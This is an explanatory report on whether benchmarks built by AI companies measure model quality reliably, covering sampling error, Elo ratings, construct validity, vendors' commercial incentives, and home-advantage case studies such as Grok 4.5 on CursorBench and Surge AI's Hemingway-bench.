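# Whether benchmarks built by AI companies can be trusted to measure model quality

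## What a vendor-built benchmark is and what trusting one means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for running AI models on them and a rule for scoring the results. The benchmarks discussed here test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to hours of work on a computer. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use the scores to choose between models, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is progressing.

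A vendor-built benchmark is one designed or paid for by a company that sells models, training data or AI products. Many of the people who write benchmarks now work for companies with a financial stake in the results. Such a company may be well placed to build a good test, because it knows what customers ask for and can afford expert graders, but it may also gain when certain models do well. How far a reader should trust the result depends on how the company built the test and what the reader is trusting it to show.

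### The four parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has tasks, a harness, a grader and a summary score. Suppose a company wants to test how well models answer customer complaints. In one task, a customer's kettle broke after seven weeks, and the model must use the order record and refund policy provided to write a reply of at most 150 words that offers the correct refund. The company writes 75 tasks like this, which are easy to grade because each has one correct refund. Complaints that the policy doesn't cover would test judgement better, but a company that needs automatic grading has a reason to leave them out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this drift towards whatever a machine can score. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments.

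The harness is the software around the model during the test. For the kettle task, it delivers the request, gives the model a tool for opening files, sets a time limit and determines whether the model may try again after an error. These settings usually matter little on simple question-and-answer tests but much more on agentic tests, where a model works through many steps with tools. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, changing only the harness moves scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

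The grader scores the model's letter. A few lines of code can grade a multiple-choice question by comparing the answer with a key, but a letter has to be read. Human readers are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a model judge, an AI model that grades the output of other models. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria for checking one answer. The kettle rubric might have five: the refund is £34, the letter stays within 150 words, it gives the deadline for returning the kettle, it admits no legal liability, and it is courteous. Code could count the words more reliably than any judge. Courtesy is partly a matter of taste, so two judges may well disagree about it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

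Finally, the company chooses how to calculate the summary score. Suppose the letter gets everything right except the return deadline. It scores 80% if the company averages the criteria, but 0% if the company reports an all-criteria pass rate, which is the share of answers that meet every criterion in their rubric. If the same thing happened on all 75 tasks, the company could truthfully publish either 80% or 0%. It could also drop the rubric and ask the judge to compare letters from two models side by side and pick the better one.

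Keeping the tasks secret also matters. If the company posts the kettle task and its rubric online, copies can end up in the training data for developers' next models. The presence of test tasks or their solutions in training data is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score without making it any better at handling complaints. Builders usually protect against this with held-out tasks, which they keep from the public and from the companies being tested. The tasks in a model developer's own benchmark can't be fully held out, because the developer is one of the companies being tested and already has them.

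### Who builds benchmarks

Model developers, the companies that train and sell AI models, have the most direct interest in the scores. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks in its 2025 release announcements, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026).

Data suppliers sell training data or practice environments to AI developers. One supplier, Surge AI, runs *Hemingway-bench*, a leaderboard of writing quality judged by professional writers from Surge's own platform. A banner above the leaderboard advertises data and training environments "off the shelf". Surge has no chatbot of its own to favor, but the developers whose models it ranks are the natural customers for the advertised products.

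Sellers of AI products build tests too. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, created τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a business such as an airline. The model must talk to a simulated customer while it looks up flights and changes bookings. Sierra has called the test "a cornerstone of AI agent evaluation".

Academic evaluators have been more critical of the same test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the university's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26 and gives examples of the faults. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and some require the agent to cancel flights when the airline's policy forbids it. A model that followed the policy would lose marks on those tasks. Outsiders could find such errors only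 because Sierra had published the tasks.

Commercial testing firms sell measurements of AI models. Artificial Analysis, which describes itself as "the independent benchmarking company for AI", has no model to promote, but it earns its income from the industry it ranks. Its price list, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, offers small organisations a subscription at $417 a month per seat and larger ones custom plans that include strategy advice.

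Epoch AI, a nonprofit evaluator, runs several well-known benchmarks itself, testing most models many times, and lets readers inspect most of the transcripts. Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of this work, though some benchmarking projects have had dedicated grants or commissions. Governments have also started evaluating models. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, launched a programme that tests volunteered models on data it keeps sealed off to prevent contamination. The programme began with only three tests and results from a single model, so it does not yet rival the company leaderboards.

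Some builders don't stay in one of these categories, and a benchmark's independence can change when its owner changes, even if its tasks stay the same. The coding-tool company Cursor ranks models on a private benchmark drawn from its own engineers' sessions, according to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own, but having its own models is also a reason to doubt its neutrality. Amplifying reports that SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, agreed to buy Cursor in June 2026.

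Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025 and looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked. They found that 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, 64.5% of authors worked in industry and 27.9% in academia.

These are shares of authors, not benchmarks, so a paper with a hundred company authors counts far more than one by two professors. An industry author also may not work for the company whose model is being tested. It is more telling that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models' results. Of those benchmarks, 52.8% dated from 2025. All of these figures cover only tests that developers chose to advertise, which may differ from the tests they use internally.

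### Whether the score is accurate

A reader learns that a model scored 40% on the complaints benchmark, two points ahead of a rival. The reader might believe that the 40% is accurate and a second run would give a similar score, that the model is better than its rival at this kind of task, or that the benchmark measures skill at handling complaints. Each belief can be true while the others are false. For example, a harness that cuts every model off too early will make all the scores too low but may not change their order, and a score can be repeatable even if the benchmark tests the wrong thing.

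Chance alone puts a limit on accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that its builder might have written. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 40% on 75 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 75), or 5.7 percentage points, and the margin is about 11 points. The model's success rate on complaints of this sort could plausibly be anything from 29% to 51%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

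The real uncertainty is often larger. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and 75 complaints about the same five shops would not be. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recalculated the error for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and got three times the figure that assumes independence. Repeated runs average out a model's inconsistency between attempts, but they cannot make up for having too few tasks. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, no amount of repetition removes more than two-thirds of the variance.

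The formula gives too wide a margin in one case, when the reader cares only about these 75 tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is the measure that matters to anyone choosing a model for work.

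None of this arithmetic accounts for mistakes in the set-up. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance alone would produce about that much variation on so few questions. But Epoch AI also cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model's τ-bench score differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model. An error bar computed from either run would not have revealed that difference.

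### Whether the ranking is right

Ranking two models depends on the gap between their scores, which has its own margin of error. If two models each score around 40% on separate sets of 75 tasks, the gap must exceed roughly 16 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Models given the same tasks tend to fail the same ones, so Miller recommends comparing their results task by task, which reduces the error. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 11 points, still far more than a two-point lead.

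Published leaderboards do contain gaps this weak. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for such comparisons, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. The other two-thirds were significant, so rankings still have some value, but the order of closely ranked models deserves more suspicion than the distance between top and bottom.

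Benchmarks for writing and conversation often have no pass or fail to count. They use pairwise comparisons and turn the results into ratings, commonly on the Elo scale that chess players use. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena, a popular site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, once ranked models by the Elo system. The formula gives the probability that model A, with rating *R*<sub>a</sub>, beats model B, with rating *R*<sub>b</sub>:

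$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

On the standard Elo scale, a model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a model with the same rating, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead. A lead that looks large on a leaderboard can therefore mean that judges prefer the leader only modestly more often. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Surge AI's writing leaderboard with a rating of 1118, and Gemini 3.6 Flash was second with 1075. If those ratings follow the standard Elo scale, the judges would prefer Claude Fable 5's text to Gemini 3.6 Flash's about 56% of the time.

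The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so a rating of 1118 does not by itself mean that the writing is good. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* points out that, in one story-writing test with ratings of this kind, a model's rating can change even if its stories don't, because ratings shift as other models join or leave the pool.

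### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Whether the kettle benchmark has it depends on how the benchmark is labelled. It looks like a reasonable test of whether models can apply a refund policy, but it would be a poor test of "writing quality", since a dull letter with the right facts would satisfy four of its five criteria. Re-running the benchmark would not reveal this problem, because the tasks and scores are the same under either label.

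Developers do relabel tests in this way. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a coding test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the release announcements featuring it described it as one. Some developers listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence".

Weak construct validity is also common in peer-reviewed benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark that a company launches in a blog post has not been through peer review.

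Construct validity can be tested, though not with a formula as simple as the one for sampling error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should agree with one another more than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second condition matters because scores can agree for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, two writing benchmarks might produce the same ranking only because both sets of judges prefer long answers. Word count would then predict each benchmark's scores as well as the other benchmark does.

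## What companies gain from building benchmarks, and whether their own models win

A company can gain from a benchmark even if its own model loses or it has no model to enter. What it gains depends on what it sells, and that affects where a reader should look for bias.

### What each kind of builder gains

Model developers mostly gain attention. Top scores bring a developer prestige, citations and public trust, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). A developer that writes the test also decides which kinds of tasks count, how long models have to do them and what a good answer looks like. It can benefit from these choices without cheating. Engineers who have spent a year improving long web searches, for example, will probably think of them when they design a benchmark. A developer can also pay someone else to build a benchmark, as OpenAI did when it funded FrontierMath,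 a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

Companies that sell a product can use their own benchmark to show it doing what they built it for. The requests in Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, are short, vague and often involve many files. Jain argues that public coding tests rely too heavily on bug fixes and puzzles, which don't match what developers ask for. Jain may well be right, but CursorBench also makes Cursor's ordinary use case the standard for everyone. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes CursorBench as an internal quality-control tool that ended up in product marketing. Other companies can use the benchmark for marketing too. Anthropic, whose Fable 5 led version 3.2, published an admiring interview with the engineer who maintains it.

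Testing firms use free leaderboards to find paying customers. Vals AI publishes rankings and sells private test suites. *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk*, by the investor research firm Sacra, explains that the public rankings persuade business buyers to trust Vals AI with tests on their own sensitive work. Arena uses the reputation of its public voting site, Chatbot Arena, to sell private evaluations. Such firms also work with the developers they rank. Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Muse Spark 1.1 for Meta before the model's release, then published an index in which it scored 51, nine points behind the leader. A testing firm needs developers to give it early access and readers to believe that it is neutral, so favouring one developer too openly would harm its business.

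Data suppliers can gain when every model does badly. A developer whose model fails on insurance documents may want to buy more training data about them.

### Surge AI's customers and leaderboards

Many of the developers that Surge AI ranks are its customers. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among Surge's clients. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. By August 2026 Surge was marketing reinforcement learning environments as its biggest product. These are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

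Surge AI confirms several of these relationships on its blog. In posts going back to 2022, it describes building a set of 8,500 school math problems for OpenAI, collecting human feedback for Anthropic, and running human evaluations of a Microsoft model. It also helped Meta build AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following. This report relies on Contrary Research for the size of the Meta and Google contracts because Surge discloses little about its finances.

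Surge had eight public benchmarks by August 2026, covering writing, mathematics, charts, office documents and other work. In one, GDP.pdf, models answer professional questions about long, complicated PDFs. Another, Riemann-bench, contains research-level mathematics problems. Surge combined the eight into a single score, the Tuesday Work Index, and has since released several more tests.

In June 2026 Surge AI announced that Anthropic had cited both tests in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Much of the announcement describes the people who wrote the tasks, including a cardiologist with 25 years of experience, a vice president at Morgan Stanley and a lawyer from Kirkland & Ellis. It ends by inviting labs to have their models evaluated or to "build expert-grade benchmarks" with Surge in their own fields. The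 following month Surge announced that OpenAI had used GDP.pdf in its GPT-5.6 release.

Surge therefore has a clear reason to make its tests hard. It reports that every frontier model scored under 30% on GDP.pdf at first release. For Riemann-bench, Surge reported in its launch post that frontier models scored under 10%, but in its June announcement it said they all scored below 40% at first release, even with web search and coding tools. Both statements can be true, but the first suggests that the models had much more left to learn. On the same blog, Surge also publishes experiments in which models improve after training on its data, which promotes that data as a way to fix the weaknesses its benchmarks reveal.

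Older benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models, so a useful replacement has to contain tasks that those models fail. Low scores therefore aren't evidence that Surge made its tests unfairly hard. But the failures might involve mistakes that a professional would care about, or they might involve unusual cases that the task writers picked because models got them wrong.

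The more obvious worry is that Surge favours its customers. Most of the large American developers are customers, so readers can't tell from the customer list which of them Surge would favour. In November 2026 Surge published a post headlined "The Smallest Claude is a Better Software Engineer Than the Biggest GPT", even though OpenAI had been a client since 2021. Earlier that autumn Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led ComplexConstraints, Surge's test of instruction following. Meta had previously worked with Surge on a similar test, so that result is worth checking against an outside benchmark.

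One rough way to check for bias toward customers is to look at the scores of developers that aren't known customers. Contrary Research names neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba as a client. On the Tuesday Work Index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 59.7 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 58.7, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 68.7. But Chinese models also trailed on Artificial Analysis's index in July, where GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 60. The comparison shows no sign of a large bias, though it could easily miss a small one because the two indexes use different scales and tested different models.

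### Reasons to build an honest test

Companies also need accurate measurements for themselves. Cursor has to decide which models and tools to offer, and a misleading benchmark would make its product worse. Jain describes checking CursorBench against real users' behaviour, partly to catch cases where code passes the grader but annoys the developer. In one experiment, the team removed the agent's semantic search tool to see which requests depended on it.

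Model developers also use test results to make safety decisions. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that, without safeguards, Meta could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in two areas, chemical and biological threats and cybersecurity. Meta's policy required it to reduce those risks before release. On such tests, companies have a commercial incentive to score low rather than high, because a low score means less work, but Meta still published a finding that required it to do more.

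These incentives encourage a company to keep its internal tests accurate, but they have much less effect on the tests it publishes, since it can use one set to make decisions and another to advertise.

The fear of being caught cheating gives published tests some protection. In April 2025 critics accused Meta of training its Llama 4 models on test questions, which a Meta executive called "simply not true". Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) brought up the accusations again when it covered the release of Muse Spark 1.1, more than a year after they were first made. Damage to a company's reputation can evidently last, but the risk of it did not prevent the Llama 4 controversy.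 That risk is also a weaker deterrent when the tasks are private and outsiders have little chance of finding a problem.

### Which models lead at launch

If companies built benchmarks that their own models would win, those models should lead the launch results. The table lists seven vendor-built benchmarks and the top model in each one's launch results. Cursor published its launch scores as a chart, and besthub.dev's *Cursor's Own Large‑Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE‑bench Rankings* identifies GPT-5.4 as the leader from that chart.

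| Benchmark | Builder | Leading model at release | Builder's own model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (2024), factual answers from documents | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Yes |
| SWE-Lancer (2025), freelance software jobs | OpenAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| PaperBench (2025), replicating AI research papers | OpenAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No, in the main comparison |
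| BrowseComp (2025), finding obscure facts online | OpenAI | OpenAI's Deep Research | Yes, with no rival models in the comparison |
| GDPval (2025), office work | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.1 | No |
| AdvancedIF (2025), instruction following | Meta, with Surge AI | A rival developer's model | No |
| CursorBench (2026), coding requests | Cursor | GPT-5.4 | No |

The builder's own model led on two of the seven benchmarks. One of those wins means very little, because OpenAI's launch results for BrowseComp compared only OpenAI systems.

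The winner on OpenAI's PaperBench depended on the harness used to run the models. In the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and beat OpenAI's o1. With a second harness that stopped models from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude scored 16.1%. OpenAI reported both results, but it could have truthfully claimed a win by reporting only the second.

Google's win on FACTS doesn't show bias either, because a developer may build a good test and also have the best model for it. Companies often publish benchmarks around the time they release new models, when their models are most likely to be ahead. If a builder were one of three or four evenly matched developers, its model would lead about a quarter to a third of the time by chance, or roughly two wins in seven. With so few benchmarks, the true rate at which builders' models win could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 64%.

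A company's benchmark can favor its own model even when that model loses. If the model trails its rivals by fifteen points on other benchmarks but by only five on the company's own, that benchmark may favor it considerably.

The table also leaves out every test that a company built and decided not to publish. Suppose a developer builds 20 benchmarks and its model leads on 8 of them. If it publishes those 8 and 4 of the others, the public will see its model lead on 8 of 12, and nobody outside the company will know that it led on 8 of 20. A company may publish some losses because they make its tests look fair and give its next model room to improve.

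### Estimating home advantage

A better approach is to compare the same models on a company's own benchmark and on similar tests that others built. Home advantage is the amount by which the company's model does better on its own company's test. Let *s* be the score of the company's model and *r* the average score of a fixed group of rivals. With *h* for the home test and *o* for the outside tests, the home advantage is

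$$H = (s_h - r_h) - (s_o - r_o)$$

If a company's model trails its rivals by three points on the company's own benchmark and by ten points on outside benchmarks, its home advantage is seven points, even though it trails on both. Subtracting the outside gap accounts for the model's general ability. Ranks can replace scores when one benchmark spreads models out much more than another.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on Cursor's own CursorBench when all the models used default settings. Composer had an advantage on CursorBench because Cursor had trained it with a simulated version of the harness and tools used in the test. Programmers who use Cursor benefit from that training, but someone choosing a model for another coding tool may not.

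Whether a company's own model leads also depends on the settings of the models it is compared with. On Cursor's version 3.2 leaderboard, the company's Composer 2.5 scored 56.1%, above GPT-5.5 at medium effort (53.8%) but below GPT-5.5 at high effort (58.4%).

### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1, both released in July 2026, drew complaints about their makers' ties to benchmarks. The ties are easiest to document for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, launched it jointly with Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy the month before.

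Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the companies trained the model together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor acknowledges that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench but doesn't know how large it was. The benchmark pairs an engineer's request with the code the engineer eventually committed, so the snapshot could contain some of the answers. Jain had presented private code as a protection against contamination, but it protects much less well once the code's owner trains models with one of the developers it ranks.

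Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch post for this reason, but the chart caption on its product page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* still lists the benchmark. The public leaderboard also includes Grok 4.5, with an asterisk and a note about the training data.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much a company's model gains from being tested on the company's own benchmark. The results below on outside benchmarks come from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), and the CursorBench results come from the version 3.2 leaderboard. The rival models are Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each at the highest effort setting listed.

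| Coding test | Grok 4.5 | Average of three rivals | Gap in points | Grok's rank among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 63.7% | +3.0 | 2nd |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 82.2% | +1.1 | 3rd |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0% | 62.1% | −0.1 | 3rd |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 69.4% | −4.7 | 3rd |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53.0% | 65.3% | −12.3 | 4th |

Grok 4.5 trails its rivals by an average of 4.0 points across the four outside results but leads them by 3.0 on CursorBench. The difference, about seven points, is its estimated home advantage. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of outside test. It would be about two points using only Terminal-Bench and about fifteen using only DeepSWE 1.1.

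The two versions of DeepSWE suggest that some of Grok 4.5's advantage comes from the harness. In version 1.0, each model ran in its own provider's harness, and Grok 4.5 matched the rivals' average. In version 1.1, every model ran in the same simple harness, and Grok 4.5 fell to last place. CursorBench uses Cursor's own agent, which Grok 4.5 had probably learned to work with during training. The calculation can't separate the effect of this familiarity from that of the leaked code.

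The estimated home advantage also depends on which outside tests are used, and here SpaceXAI chose them. A later version of its launch page adds SWE Marathon, where Grok 4.5 scored 29%, ahead of Opus 4.8 (26%) and Fable 5 (24%). Including that test would make the estimate smaller.

Later Grok models have done less well on CursorBench. Cursor promised to remove the leaked data from future training and wrote new tasks for CursorBench 4.0. On a copy of Cursor's leaderboard from early November 2026, Grok 4.7 was behind eight other models at their best settings, whereas Grok 4.5 had been behind only three. The drop could reflect the loss of an unfair advantage, but several strong rivals had also come out in the meantime.

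It has since become harder for Cursor to judge models fairly. IDC (2026) reports that SpaceX's acquisition has put Cursor in the same corporate group as Grok, and that OpenAI's withdrawal has reduced Cursor's direct access to OpenAI's models. A leaderboard that can't include a major rival's newest models may make the remaining models look better than they are. Epoch AI copies the CursorBench scores on its website from Cursor, so they aren't independent confirmation.

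### Muse Spark 1.1 and Humanity's Last Exam

Meta has ties to Scale AI, a data supplier that organised Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Many developers use this benchmark, a set of difficult academic questions. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the organising team. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, to run Meta Superintelligence Labs, which makes Muse Spark. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale AI after the deal.

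Meta's evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 uses all 2,500 public questions from the exam. It also takes the model's scores on two other tests, MCP Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, directly from Scale AI. A careful reader would want to know about these ties.

None of this shows that anyone manipulated a score. Scale AI and its partners released the exam five months before Meta's investment, and any developer can download the public questions. The private questions are more sensitive because Meta now owns almost half of a company that helped create them. Scale Labs describes them as a held-out set for checking whether models have overfitted to the public ones. No published evidence shows that Meta has seen them.

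The scores also don't suggest that models do much better on benchmarks connected to their own developers. On the exam connected to the leader of Meta's lab, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's first Muse Spark model at 39.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta reported 58% for the same model in a different mode, so that figure isn't comparable. The same article reports that Muse Spark led on the hardest part of HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI built, with 42.8% against GPT-5.4's 40.1%, though Meta ran that comparison itself. Artificial Analysis (2026) later put Muse Spark 1.1 at 45% on the exam.

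### An experiment on who writes the questions

Comparisons like these mix the effects of everything a company controls, from the tasks to the harness. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) isolate one part of the problem by testing whether models do better on questions that a model from the same company wrote.

The benchmark is about software version numbers. For example, a program might require a version of some component above 1.2, and the model must decide whether a particular version qualifies. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote 60 of the 240 questions from identical instructions, and the other 60 came from the official tests for three software packaging systems. The researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and computed the correct ones with two independent programs, so no model could benefit from a lenient grader. They kept a question only if both programs agreed.

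Chen and Liu then gave the questions to six models and compared each model's accuracy on its own company's questions with its accuracy on the other two companies' questions.

| Model | Own company's questions | Other companies' questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
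| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

None of the five positive differences is statistically significant. Only Gemini's result is significant, and it goes against a home advantage.

The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate advantage. With 60 questions in one group and 120 in the other, and accuracy around 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points. A model would need to score roughly 12 points higher on its own company's questions for the difference to be statistically significant. A five-point advantage would matter a great deal on a leaderboard, but this test would usually miss it.

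A simpler explanation for the whole pattern is that Gemini may have written the hardest questions. Gemini would then do badly on its own set, and the Claude and GPT models would appear to do better on theirs because the questions from other companies would include Gemini's. Comparing all six models on each company's questions separately would show whether this happened.

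## How writing quality is judged

No computer program can settle which of two poems is better, whereas Chen and Liu could use one to settle every question about software versions. Surge AI gives the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. Anyone can check that the result is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a dull poem would pass all three checks. It is harder to write a rubric for what readers value in a poem, partly because one good poem may be funny and another sad.

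The builder of a writing benchmark has to rely on someone's taste. Some builders hire professional writers, who read closely. Others let the public vote, which brings in far more judgements, but from people who may not read to the end. The cheapest option is to have a model judge the writing. EQ-Bench's writing test uses a Claude model as its judge, and testing a new model costs about $10, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the test.

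### How Hemingway-bench works

The judges for Hemingway-bench include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. All had high scores on Surge's platform for both writing and judging writing, based on hundreds of completed tasks.

The prompts come in two kinds. Real-world prompts imitate what people ask chatbots for, such as a bedtime story, a business document or an email to a landlord. Many are written as hastily as real messages, including a line-and-a-half request for a story about going from "hs to college" in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The harder prompts test whether a model can control style, stay consistent over a long text and follow creative constraints. One example is a request for writing in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

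A judge reads two answers to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them, then scores each for overall quality and for eight narrower qualities: implicit intent (whether the answer fits what the person wanted but didn't spell out), creativity, writing quality, truthfulness, coherence, instruction following, verbosity and humour. Judges also explain their choices in writing. One said that a story by Kimi K2.5 made no sense at first and began to work only in the third paragraph, so a judge reading in a hurry might well have voted for the other story.

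Surge collected more than 5,000 of these comparisons for the launch in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash came first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. By August, Surge's leaderboard had 35 models, with Claude Fable 5 in first place. The two Gemini models had fallen to eighth and ninth, one rating point apart, and Opus 4.5 was 17th.

### What the error bars allow

Fable 5's August rating was 1118, 43 points above second-placed Gemini 3.6 Flash, which implies that it wins about 56% of comparisons between the two. Surge gives an interval of 1097 to 1139 for Fable 5 and 1053 to 1097 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the lead has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, and Fable 5 would win between 52% and 60% of the comparisons.

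Fable 5 is probably ahead, but the order of the next eight models means little. By the same calculation, no two of them differ significantly, and they come from four developers. The gap between first and last place is much clearer, as Fable 5 should beat Amazon's Nova 2 Pro, which came last with 754, in about 89% of comparisons.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. A margin of 21 points is roughly what 1,000 independent comparisons per model would give. If the same judges and prompts recur many times, the comparisons are not independent and the uncertainty is larger, as Miller found for reading questions that shared a passage.

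### Surge's case against EQ-Bench

Surge presents Hemingway-bench as an improvement on two popular alternatives, and mainly criticises EQ-Bench Creative Writing, built by the developer Sam Paech. The current version of Paech's benchmark has 32 prompts, and each model answers every prompt three times. The judge's scores no longer separated the best models on the previous version, so Paech chose subjects that models handle badly, including humour, romance, physical space and unusual narrators.

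A Claude model first scores each piece against a rubric. It then compares the piece on nine criteria with work by similarly ranked models, and marks the size of each win with one to five plus signs. A formula similar to Elo turns the wins into ratings.

Surge says its own analysis found that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time." In its best example, the Rita Mae Brown story, several Surge judges unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's version to Kimi K2 Instruct's. Surge says Kimi ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time, and in August it ranked 33rd of 35 on Hemingway-bench. One judge counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of Kimi's version and complained that the story runs on for years after college.

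EQ-Bench's judge chose Kimi's story over Gemini's, even though it marked Kimi down for wordiness and poetic overload, the fault that bothered the human readers. Gemini received only three plus signs on those two criteria, while Kimi received 28 on the other seven. A judge can detect a serious fault and still pick the wrong story if the rubric counts that fault as a small part of the total.

The 43% figure is harder to assess than the example. The phrase "as little as" suggests that it was the lowest of several results, but Surge doesn't report the others or the number of comparisons. If ties are excluded, a judge that picked at random would agree with the experts half the time, and it would take about 200 comparisons to distinguish 43% from that.

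Surge may also have used EQ-Bench's judge on writing it wasn't designed to assess. In another example, a mother wants a text message to end her relationship. EQ-Bench's judge ranked a message with headings and numbered reasons higher, partly for its richer "world and atmosphere". That is a bad choice, but the criterion was written for fiction. Surge doesn't say how much of the disagreement came from stories and how much from emails and texts.

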